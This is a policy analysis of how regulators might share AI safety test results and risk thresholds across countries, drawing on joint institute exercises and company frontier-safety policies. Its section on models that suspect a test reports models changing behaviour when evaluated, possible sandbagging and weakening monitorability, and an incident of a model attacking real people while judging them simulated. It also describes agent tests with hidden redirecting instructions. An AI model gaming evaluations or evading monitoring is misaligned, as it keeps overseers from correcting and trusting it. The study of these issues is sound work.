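The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, an international treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, lets countries choose how to meet one of its main requirements but doesn't require them to accept each other's rules. Under Article 3, a country that joins must address the risks that private companies' use of AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It can either apply the convention's principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the convention's purpose. It must declare which option it has chosen, and can change its choice later.

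This gives governments roughly the freedom that Article 55(2) gives companies. One country could pass a law on frontier models while another relied on existing consumer and product law, and both might meet the convention. But the convention does not oblige either country to accept the other's measures, so a developer could not use the first country's approval to claim an exemption in the second.

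One American bill named a foreign regime. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which in practice would have meant the Code. The bill also accepted an agreement to let a federal agency test the developer's models, or compliance with another state's substantially similar framework.

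OpenAI supported SB 3444, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, but Illinois instead enacted the law with yearly audits. SB 3444 shows how easily a legislature can accept a foreign regime without evaluating it, since no Illinois official would have had to find that the Code protected people as well as the state's own requirements, or check again after the Code changed.

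SB 3444 also had no provision making a breach of the Code a breach of state law, as the enacted state laws do for the chosen federal rule. It required only that the developer agree to be bound by the Code. Read literally, the bill would have let a developer sign the Code, ignore it, and keep its protection from lawsuits after a disaster that killed a hundred people.

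## Whether a safety test run in one country can count in another

The European AI Office can consider a foreign test result when it judges a developer's compliance, but Article 55 does not specify how much weight to give it. Suppose South Korea's AI safety institute tests the San Francisco company's new model and reports that it completed 42% of a set of hacking tasks. The AI Office could repeat the test to check the result. It could compare the result with the 30% that a French institute measured for a rival's model. Or it could rely on the Korean result and decide, without running its own test, that the developer needs no further safeguards.

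The AI Office needs the tasks, code and settings to repeat the test. It can compare the two models only if it knows that the 12-point gap comes from the models and not from the testers. It can rely on the result only if it knows that the test measured a risk European law covers and that the model now on sale is the one the Koreans tested.

A test can be easy to repeat and still be a poor basis for a decision. A model will get nearly the same score every time on a school chemistry quiz, but the score is weak evidence of what it knows about nerve agents. A week of attacks on a model by skilled testers can't be repeated exactly, yet a regulator that knows the team and has read its notes might reasonably act on the findings.

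### Three institutes and one maths test

Government institutes in the Network have tried joint testing three times.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Mainly English; fourteen for general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests and attempts to get around safeguards | Ten |
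| July 2025 | The same nine | Two models as agents for fraud and data leaks; two others for hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking | Nine for fraud and leaks |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network then called itself, reported that two teams in the first exercise got surprisingly different scores for the same model on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Singapore measured 89.9% correct answers and the Americans 96.4%, so the model's measured error rate was almost three times as high in Singapore.

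The scores alone would not have revealed the cause, which the teams found by exchanging code and output logs and reading the transcripts together. Their programs differed in how they picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much text they let the model write while reasoning. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, while Britain's was 94.8%.

On the reading test, SQuAD2.0, the scores differed because the teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage, to test whether a model makes one up. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer improving the prompt, and it scored 82.7.

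None of these scores is wrong. The British one is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one is closer to what a user who makes an effort could get. But if a regulator had set a limit of 80, only the American result would have exceeded it. These tests were easy and harmless, and models already did well on them, so the testers' effort could well matter more on a hard test of weapons-related skills.

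### When the graders disagree

The second exercise was meant to test whether results change with the language, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

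*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against attempts to trick the models. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to these only about half the time.

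The automatic grader disagreed with the human graders in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% in Japanese. When they disagreed, the automatic grader had most often accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained what the sample would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The automatic grader passed the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human grader failed it for encouraging the test.

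If Japan had used the automatic grader and Singapore had used people, the same answers could have received quite different safety scores. Most languages also had only a few human graders, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again.

### Agents make the comparison harder

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out a task. It was meant to improve testing methods, not to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). In the part on fraud and leaks, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each language. Some requests were openly criminal, while others were harmless but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger.

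*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. An agent could fail without doing anything dangerous, by refusing a harmless request or not managing to use its tools, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed for reasons like these. A foreign regulator would need separate results for each type of task to tell whether an agent is dangerous or just fails at harmless tasks.

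The numbers are also imprecise. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points at 95% confidence. If two countries each used a different set of 156 tasks, their results would have to differ by about eleven points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Grading adds more error. Depending on the language, one automatic grader disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Both missed the criminal purpose of a request to move money out of stolen accounts.

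Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the EU's AI Office and Australia tested hacking with two public sets of practice tasks, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and the easier Intercode (79 tasks). They agreed on starting settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

Most changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit added almost no successes. Choosing words more randomly lowered one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's. The choice of task set mattered most, so a hacking score is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

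Chance also had a large effect on the results. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and the other model did so in 45. A tester who tried each task once would have got a noticeably different list of successes on a second run. About five attempts per task removed most of the uncertainty that repetition could remove.

Some failures were the testers' fault. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models ran into problems in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved another way, but such problems could make a model look safer in one country than in another.

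The finding on token limits is already out of date. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic's Mythos Preview first came out, UK AISI tested a newer version. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. The institute also warned that a limit of 2.5 million tokens, though useful for comparing models, understated what the newest ones could do. It has run experiments with up to 100 million tokens. Regulators cannot set one permanent limit, because a limit that was generous for the models of 2025 was too low a year later.

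### What to fix and what to report

In February 2026, the Network published its first list of points its members agreed on. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report the uncertainty of their results. They did not agree on how much to share about dangerous abilities or how flexible a common report template should be.

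In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed guidance for outside evaluators, its *Best Practice* for automated evaluations. The guidance's most useful rule for regulators is that evaluators should always grade models by the same criteria and with the same graders, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on the purpose of the test.

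This rule makes sense because identical prompts can be unfair when a format that suits one developer's model works poorly with another's and makes it look less capable than it is. But if prompts can vary, a score partly reflects how hard the testers tried, as it did on the reading test in 2024. The Network therefore wants evaluators to record every setting they tried, including the ones they dropped.

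It also recommends that evaluators improve their prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another, because the prompts might work only on the questions used to improve them. As a rule of thumb, evaluators might use 70–80% of the questions for improving prompts and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. For a set as small as Cybench, however, this would leave only eight to twelve tasks for the final score, and one lucky success would raise it by around ten points.

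The table lists what a second regulator would need for each use of a result. It combines the Network's advice with what went wrong in the exercises.

| Item | To compare two results | To rely on one result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability measured | The same definition in both tests | A link to a risk that the second regulator's rules cover |
| Test items | The same items, or sets of similar difficulty | Reason to think the model did not see the answers in training |
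| Model version and safeguards | Safeguards on in both tests, or off in both | The version now on sale, and a record of which safeguards were on |
| Elicitation | Similar effort, even if prompts differ | A record of what the testers tried |
| Computing budget | The same limit | A limit beyond which scores barely rise |
| Grading | The same criteria and graders | Checks of automatic graders against people |
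| Number of trials | Similar numbers, combined in the same way | Enough attempts to separate ability from luck |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error for the difference | A margin of error that stays on one side of the threshold |

How testers combine the results of repeated attempts can affect a model's score more than the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and testers make ten independent attempts per task. The expected score is 10% if they average the results, but 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, if they count a task as solved when at least one attempt works. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one when an attacker gets a single chance.

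Suppose the AI Office requires extra safeguards at 50% (an invented threshold) and the Korean institute gives a margin of error of five points. The top of the range for the Korean result is then 47%, which is below the threshold, so the AI Office could rely on the result if the other conditions held. If the score was still climbing when the model ran out of tokens, the AI Office could not rely on it, because an attacker with more money to spend might get past 50%. It could instead ask the Korean institute to rerun only that part with a larger token budget, which would cost much less than a new evaluation.

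### What the guidance leaves out

The Network's guidance covers a narrow class of tests, mostly question-and-answer tests of a model's knowledge and reasoning. It excludes tests of agents, safeguards and propensities (what a model tends to do), as well as studies of how much a model helps people with a task. It also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results.

The guidance excludes agents, safeguards and propensities, which cover much of what regulators want to know about the San Francisco company's model. They want to know whether it can break into a network (agents), whether a customer can talk it into helping with a virus (safeguards), and whether it deceives its developer (propensities). The guidance would help most with a question set on virology.

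Some of these gaps exist because researchers have not settled the methods. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 UK AISI criticised many tests of whether models scheme against their users for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Researchers who run these tests replied that extreme scenarios show what a model can do, even if they do not show how often it would do it. The Network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

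The Network took the guidance's main design principles from NIST AI 800-2, a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, of which CAISI is part. The Network added more advice on elicitation and refers readers to the draft for more on agents. NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. An evaluator who follows either document will therefore have done much of what the other recommends.

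The resemblance comes partly from American influence. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the February consensus reflects much of CAISI's work and that CAISI will continue to advocate for American interests in the Network. Other governments may want to check that the tests also suit their own languages and risks, though American influence does not make the methods worse.

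Like the Network's guidance, the American draft focuses on capabilities. Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to the draft, argues that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. The difference could matter to a regulator because an agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks might fail at the same tasks every time or at different ones each day.

NIST AI 800-3 describes statistical methods for analyzing test scores. NIST tested 22 models on three public question sets and estimated how well each would do on similar questions it hadn't been asked. It also separated the sources of variation in the scores and estimated how hard each question was. These methods could help two regulators compare results from different question sets, provided that both sets cover the same ability.

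The EU's Code, in Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter, requires developers that sign it to run model evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The joint exercises illustrate all three. Singapore's first maths score lacked internal validity because it partly measured a fault in the testers' program. External validity, which means that a result holds outside the test, was a problem in the third exercise. A simulated version of the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept some of the site's ordinary search commands, so agents made errors by using commands that work on the real site. To reproduce the results, the teams needed each other's code and logs.

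Following the Network's guidance would do much to make an evaluation internally valid and reproducible. External validity is harder to show. Alex Mallen, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and other evaluators told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that results are often weak evidence of how a model behaves outside the tested setting. Regulators could therefore agree that a foreign institute did its work properly and still need evidence about how people use the model in their own country.

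### Tests that nobody can publish

Regulators cannot publish good questions about growing a dangerous virus. The questions could help attackers, and once online they might end up in the next model's training data, so that it would score well without being more capable. In its contribution to the Network's discussions, Canada's AI safety institute recommends openness about the purpose and method of a test. It would withhold data on weapons and cyberattacks and details of how to defeat safeguards, as UK AISI describes.

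Under this approach, a second regulator can read how the first one ran the test but cannot check whether the questions were good. One solution is for the second regulator's experts to inspect the questions in the first regulator's offices, without taking copies. Another is for the first regulator to keep the questions and run the test at the second's request. For example, the Korean institute could run its secret test on any model the AI Office asked about, if the developer gave it access.

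Two regulators with separate secret tests could also calibrate them against each other. Each would run its own test on the same ten older models, and if the scores were correlated, the regulators could convert a score on one test into an approximate score on the other. The conversion would be least reliable for a new model that scored higher than all ten, which is the case regulators care about most.

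NIST has started a programme that scores models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme shows that an evaluator can publish test scores while keeping the questions private. It begins with models that process both images and text, so it does not yet do this for weapons-related skills.

### Languages, laws and local targets

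A test can also stop measuring what it was designed to measure when it is used in another country. In the second exercise, Canadian graders judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law. One prompt was meant to get the models to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, so complying with the prompt was not an infringement there.

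Similar problems can arise with more serious harms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the same answer can be low-risk in one place and dangerous in another, depending on local infrastructure, institutions and attackers. For example, instructions for disabling a certain type of electrical controller are more dangerous in a country whose power grid uses it.

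Regulators could divide safety tests into a common core and a local supplement. Tests of dangerous abilities seem to belong mostly in the core. In the first exercise, Llama did better in English than in any other language, and an attacker in Nairobi can translate an English answer. If a model is most capable in English, an English test gives a cautious estimate of its dangerous abilities for every country.

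Tests of safeguards need more local work, because a filter that stops a request in English may miss it in Korean. Regulators also should not assume that English is always the safest language. In the second exercise, privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in some other languages. English scored about 8 points below the best-performing language for one model and 14 points below it for the other.

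### Models that suspect a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. But in some scenarios, Anthropic's models have recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model that suspects it is being tested might hide bad behaviour, and testers may find this harder to notice in future. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems seem to be weakening. Anthropic also warns in its risk report that a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on a test of dangerous abilities.

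A model that suspects it is being tested can still look less safe than it does in real use. OpenAI's researchers compared how six models handled warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

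The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warnings as a trick. Two countries could therefore get different results from the same model because one country's test looked more like an attempt to trick it. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones.

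OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* partly defends such tests. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped to rank them. A foreign regulator might then trust the finding that one model heeds warnings more often than another, but not the exact rate for either. A ranking would be of limited use to a regulator whose rules set an absolute threshold.

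More realistic tests should help, though each generation of models gets better at spotting what is artificial. Evaluators can also report how often a model suspected a test, as the Network recommends, but this count does not show how much the suspicions changed the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but said little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

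OpenAI could estimate the effect because it had records of real use. A government institute usually has none, so a regulator that wants to rely on a foreign test of a model's behaviour should ask the developer for a similar comparison, with users' identities removed.

Bad test results deserve more weight than good ones. In July 2026, during a British hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. In later simulations, it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes the situation is simulated.

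The AI Office could apply the same principle to foreign tests. If the Korean institute found that the San Francisco company's model had tried to switch off its monitoring, the AI Office should ask the developer for an explanation without waiting to repeat the test. If the institute found no such attempt, the AI Office would still need to know whether the model had suspected it was being tested.

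## Whether different regimes can share risk thresholds

If the AI Office accepts the Korean institute's result, it still has to decide whether a model that completes 42% of the hacking tasks needs extra safeguards, as does the South Korean ministry. If they disagree about how much harm the public should have to bear, they might still set the threshold at the same score, or the disagreement might make a common threshold impossible.

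### What a threshold can measure

| Kind of threshold | What it measures | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Deciding before training which models a law covers | A poor guide to what a model can do |
| Capability | What a model can do in a test | Deciding when to add safeguards | Leaves open how much harm will follow |
| Expected harm | Average deaths or losses per year | Comparing different risks and deciding how much to accept | Needs estimates that nobody can check for rare events |
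| Rate of progress | How fast models are improving | Warning that safeguards and laws may fall behind | Not tied to any particular harm |

An expected-harm threshold is a numerical risk threshold. It is hard to apply directly because the same capability can lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on who can use the model and how well potential victims defend themselves. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed using it to set capability thresholds instead. A regulator or company decides how much expected harm it will tolerate, then estimates how capable a model would have to be to cause that much, and sets its capability threshold there. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build on this proposal to look for thresholds that all developers could share.

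At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. This wording describes a risk threshold, but the companies mostly set capability thresholds, which METR found in nine of twelve published safety policies in December 2025. The promise also let each company choose its own thresholds.

### Why company thresholds are hard to compare

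| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
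| Biological and chemical weapons, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | High: meaningfully helps novices to create known threats | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Biological and chemical weapons, higher level | Replaces the scarce experts a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or does all the technical work without people | None |
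| Automated AI research | Could replace the company's whole research staff, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress substantially faster than in the past |

Anthropic's entries on weapons and research come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the rest from Anterola and colleagues. Some of this wording may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after an upcoming model, Astra, came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. Much of the old text dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by December. In May,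 Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons to more closely fit the danger it had in mind, according to the change log of Anthropic (2026). It had previously admitted that, on a literal reading of the old wording, many models already gave significant help.

OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes the harm that would follow. A model that automates attacks on reasonably well-defended companies would reach OpenAI's High level, but it might not reach Google DeepMind's threshold if few criminals could access it.

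The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021 for the lower biological level, while Anthropic compares it with the best AI models of 2023 for novel weapons. Suppose, with invented figures, that novices complete a laboratory task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 20% with the models of 2023 and 36% with a new model. The new model makes them 3.6 times as successful as the 2021 tools did, but only 1.8 times as successful as the 2023 models did. If two regulators each set their threshold at a doubling but used these different baselines, only the one using the 2021 baseline would find that the model had crossed it.

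OpenAI also considers marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other developers' models. If a competitor's model already lets novices succeed 30% of the time, a new model that raises this to 36% improves their chances by only a fifth. This comparison is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model does little good when a similar one is on sale. But each release raises the baseline for the next. If five releases in a row each improved novices' chances by a fifth, none would come close to doubling them, but together they would make novices about two and a half times as successful.

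Anthropic has also made its policy depend more on its competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level of capability. Anthropic promised to apply them whatever other companies did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. The change may be smaller than it looks, because *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the new version, says Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If a regulator copied this approach, its standard could weaken when a company in another country behaved badly.

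Companies also differ in how sure they must be that a model has reached a threshold before they act. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until September, after more tests. Two countries with identical thresholds would have treated Astra differently in August if one required proof that a model had reached the threshold and the other required proof that it had not.

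It can even be unclear whether a threshold applies to a developer or to a single model. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before stated that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about the company's research as a whole and the second is about one model. A law for developers above the threshold would therefore have covered Anthropic, but a law for models above it would not have covered Mythos 5.2.

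Regulators cannot settle these differences by comparing test scores, because Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which results would mean that a model has crossed a threshold. It wants developers to argue strongly that their models are safe, and concedes that companies may disagree about what a good argument is. OpenAI is moving in a similar direction, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out early guidelines for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. Such arguments can include evidence that a fixed score leaves out, but they make it harder to tell whether two companies apply the same standard.

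### Turning capability into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum floors, which every company would have to meet and could exceed, together with a common way to measure them. For cyberattacks, they start from a simple formula:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They apply it to ten kinds of cybercrime. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview leads to 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these extra attempts succeed. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Across all ten kinds, the extra harm is $67.9 billion a year if the developer sells access to the public.

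The next step adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Public access counts as 1, and other forms of release count as more or less than 1.

| Form of release | Exposure compared with public access | Extra expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published for download | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
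| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The range for vetted customers is wide because a petty fraudster rarely passes an identity check, while a foreign intelligence service can pose as an ordinary business. To get below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. Developers already vary their protections similarly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate measures for research, internal use and public release. Adjusting for exposure also means that two regulators with the same risk threshold could reasonably reach different decisions about the same model if the developer sold it to everybody in one country but only to vetted customers in the other.

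None of these dollar figures is reliable enough to put in a law, and Anterola and colleagues present them as illustrations. Their calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of crime to add up to this total, and the release factors are also their own assumptions.

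The chance of success is just as uncertain. The 60% figure comes from a simulated attack described below. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% when they instead multiply estimates for each phase of a real attack, such as breaking into the network and moving through it. Using 8.4% would lower the estimated extra harm from attacks on large companies from $12 billion to $1.7 billion.

The total could be too low because the model counts only the additional attacks. If AI also raised existing attackers' success rate from 50% to 60%, the extra harm in the same category would be $32 billion. The total could also be too high, because the model assumes that AI does not help defenders, although companies already use it to find and fix flaws.

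The results also depend surprisingly little on a model's hacking skill. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in expected harm, because nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, commodity malware and other common crimes that don't require such skill. Expected harm therefore passes $1 billion long before a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. If $1 billion were the risk threshold, Koessler's method would put the capability threshold much lower than Anterola and colleagues do.

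### A floor at the first complete attack

The proposed floor for cyberattacks has a separate justification. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network. UK AISI has used this simulation to track several generations of models.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
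| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with a tenth of the computing budget) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, so Anterola and colleagues treat the first completion as a real change in what models can do. They also consider it easier to defend as a threshold than a figure such as 5%, which somebody would have to justify against 4% and 6%.

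The two models at the bottom of the table show what a common floor might change. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, introduced safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview completed the attack more often, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Under the proposed floor, both companies would have had to act. Still, a company can restrict a model without a formal threshold, so the lack of one does not show that Anthropic released Mythos Preview without safeguards.

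A common floor would also need a fixed computing budget, which Anterola and colleagues set at 100 million tokens. Models completed up to 59% more with that budget than with 10 million tokens, and were still improving at the higher limit.

The first completion probably no longer distinguishes the leading models. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra, given suitable tools, could discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own. Anterola and colleagues allow for such progress with two higher floors, one for finding and exploiting real flaws and another for breaking into well-defended targets, but they have worked these out in less detail.

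### One success in how many attempts?

Anterola and colleagues do not want a decision to depend on one noisy result, so their rule uses a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range of the success rates consistent with a test result. For 2 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 3% to 56%. The floor applies if the interval's lower end is above zero.

However, this rule is in practice the same as "at least one success", so it does not guard against a single lucky run. The bottom of the interval is zero only if the model never succeeds. One success in ten gives an interval from 0.25% to about 45%, which is enough to trigger the floor.

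A model is unlikely to get through 32 steps by guessing, so one success is good evidence that it can sometimes complete the attack. But the chance of seeing at least one success depends on how many attempts the testers allow. If the model's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* attempts.

| True success rate | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 50 attempts |
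|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of staying below the floor in ten attempts, but only an 8% chance in fifty. Even if two countries each made ten attempts with this model, there would be a 48% chance that only one of them would trigger the floor. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, but do not propose a number. If each country fixed its own number, they would not have a common threshold.

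Regulators could guard against a lucky run by requiring the bottom of the interval to be above 5%. A model would then need 3 successes in 10 attempts or 7 in 50. GPT-5.5, with 2 in 10, would not have met this requirement. With only ten attempts, the rule would also miss many dangerous models. A model with a true success rate of 20% would meet the requirement only 32% of the time, compared with about 90% with fifty attempts.

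A more cautious regulator could require the developer to show that the success rate is below 5%. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need 59 failures in a row. The choice of rule determines whether the regulator is more likely to burden a safe model or overlook a dangerous one, so countries with different levels of protection may well disagree about it.

### One disaster or a year of small losses

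California and New York define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues use the same $1 billion figure as a limit on expected harm from all incidents in a year, and acknowledge that the two measures differ.

The difference could change which risks a regulator worries about. A million frauds of $1,000 each would reach the yearly limit, though none would come close to the legal definition of a catastrophe. A 1% yearly chance of an attack costing $50 billion has an expected cost of $500 million, which is under the yearly limit, even though the attack itself would be fifty times the law's threshold.

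The two measures also count different costs. California's SB 53 counts property damage, while the $500 billion cybercrime estimate includes spending on defence and response. Anthropic's policy uses a third definition, in which "catastrophic risk" means the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents.

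Regulators could ask developers for separate estimates of the yearly chance of a single incident causing more than, for example, 50, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. California could use the estimate for 50 deaths, and another regime could use the one for 100,000. The estimates would be very uncertain, but separating them by incident size would prevent many petty frauds from being counted together as a catastrophe.

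### Why the method gives no biological floor

Anterola and colleagues could not derive a floor for biological weapons. The formula is the same, but researchers cannot observe any of its three terms. There have been effectively no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has measured how often an attacker would succeed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. A wrong estimate may therefore never conflict with the data, as one about cybercrime eventually would.

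Biology also has no test like the simulated network attack. Anterola and colleagues looked for one that was hard enough for current models, independently validated, and broad enough to cover an attack from planning to delivery, but found none. Leading models scored about 52% on one virology test, compared with 22% for experts, but that test mainly measures practical laboratory knowledge. Anthropic's trials, which measure how much a model helps people, come closer to covering the whole process. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, and outside researchers cannot repeat the trials.

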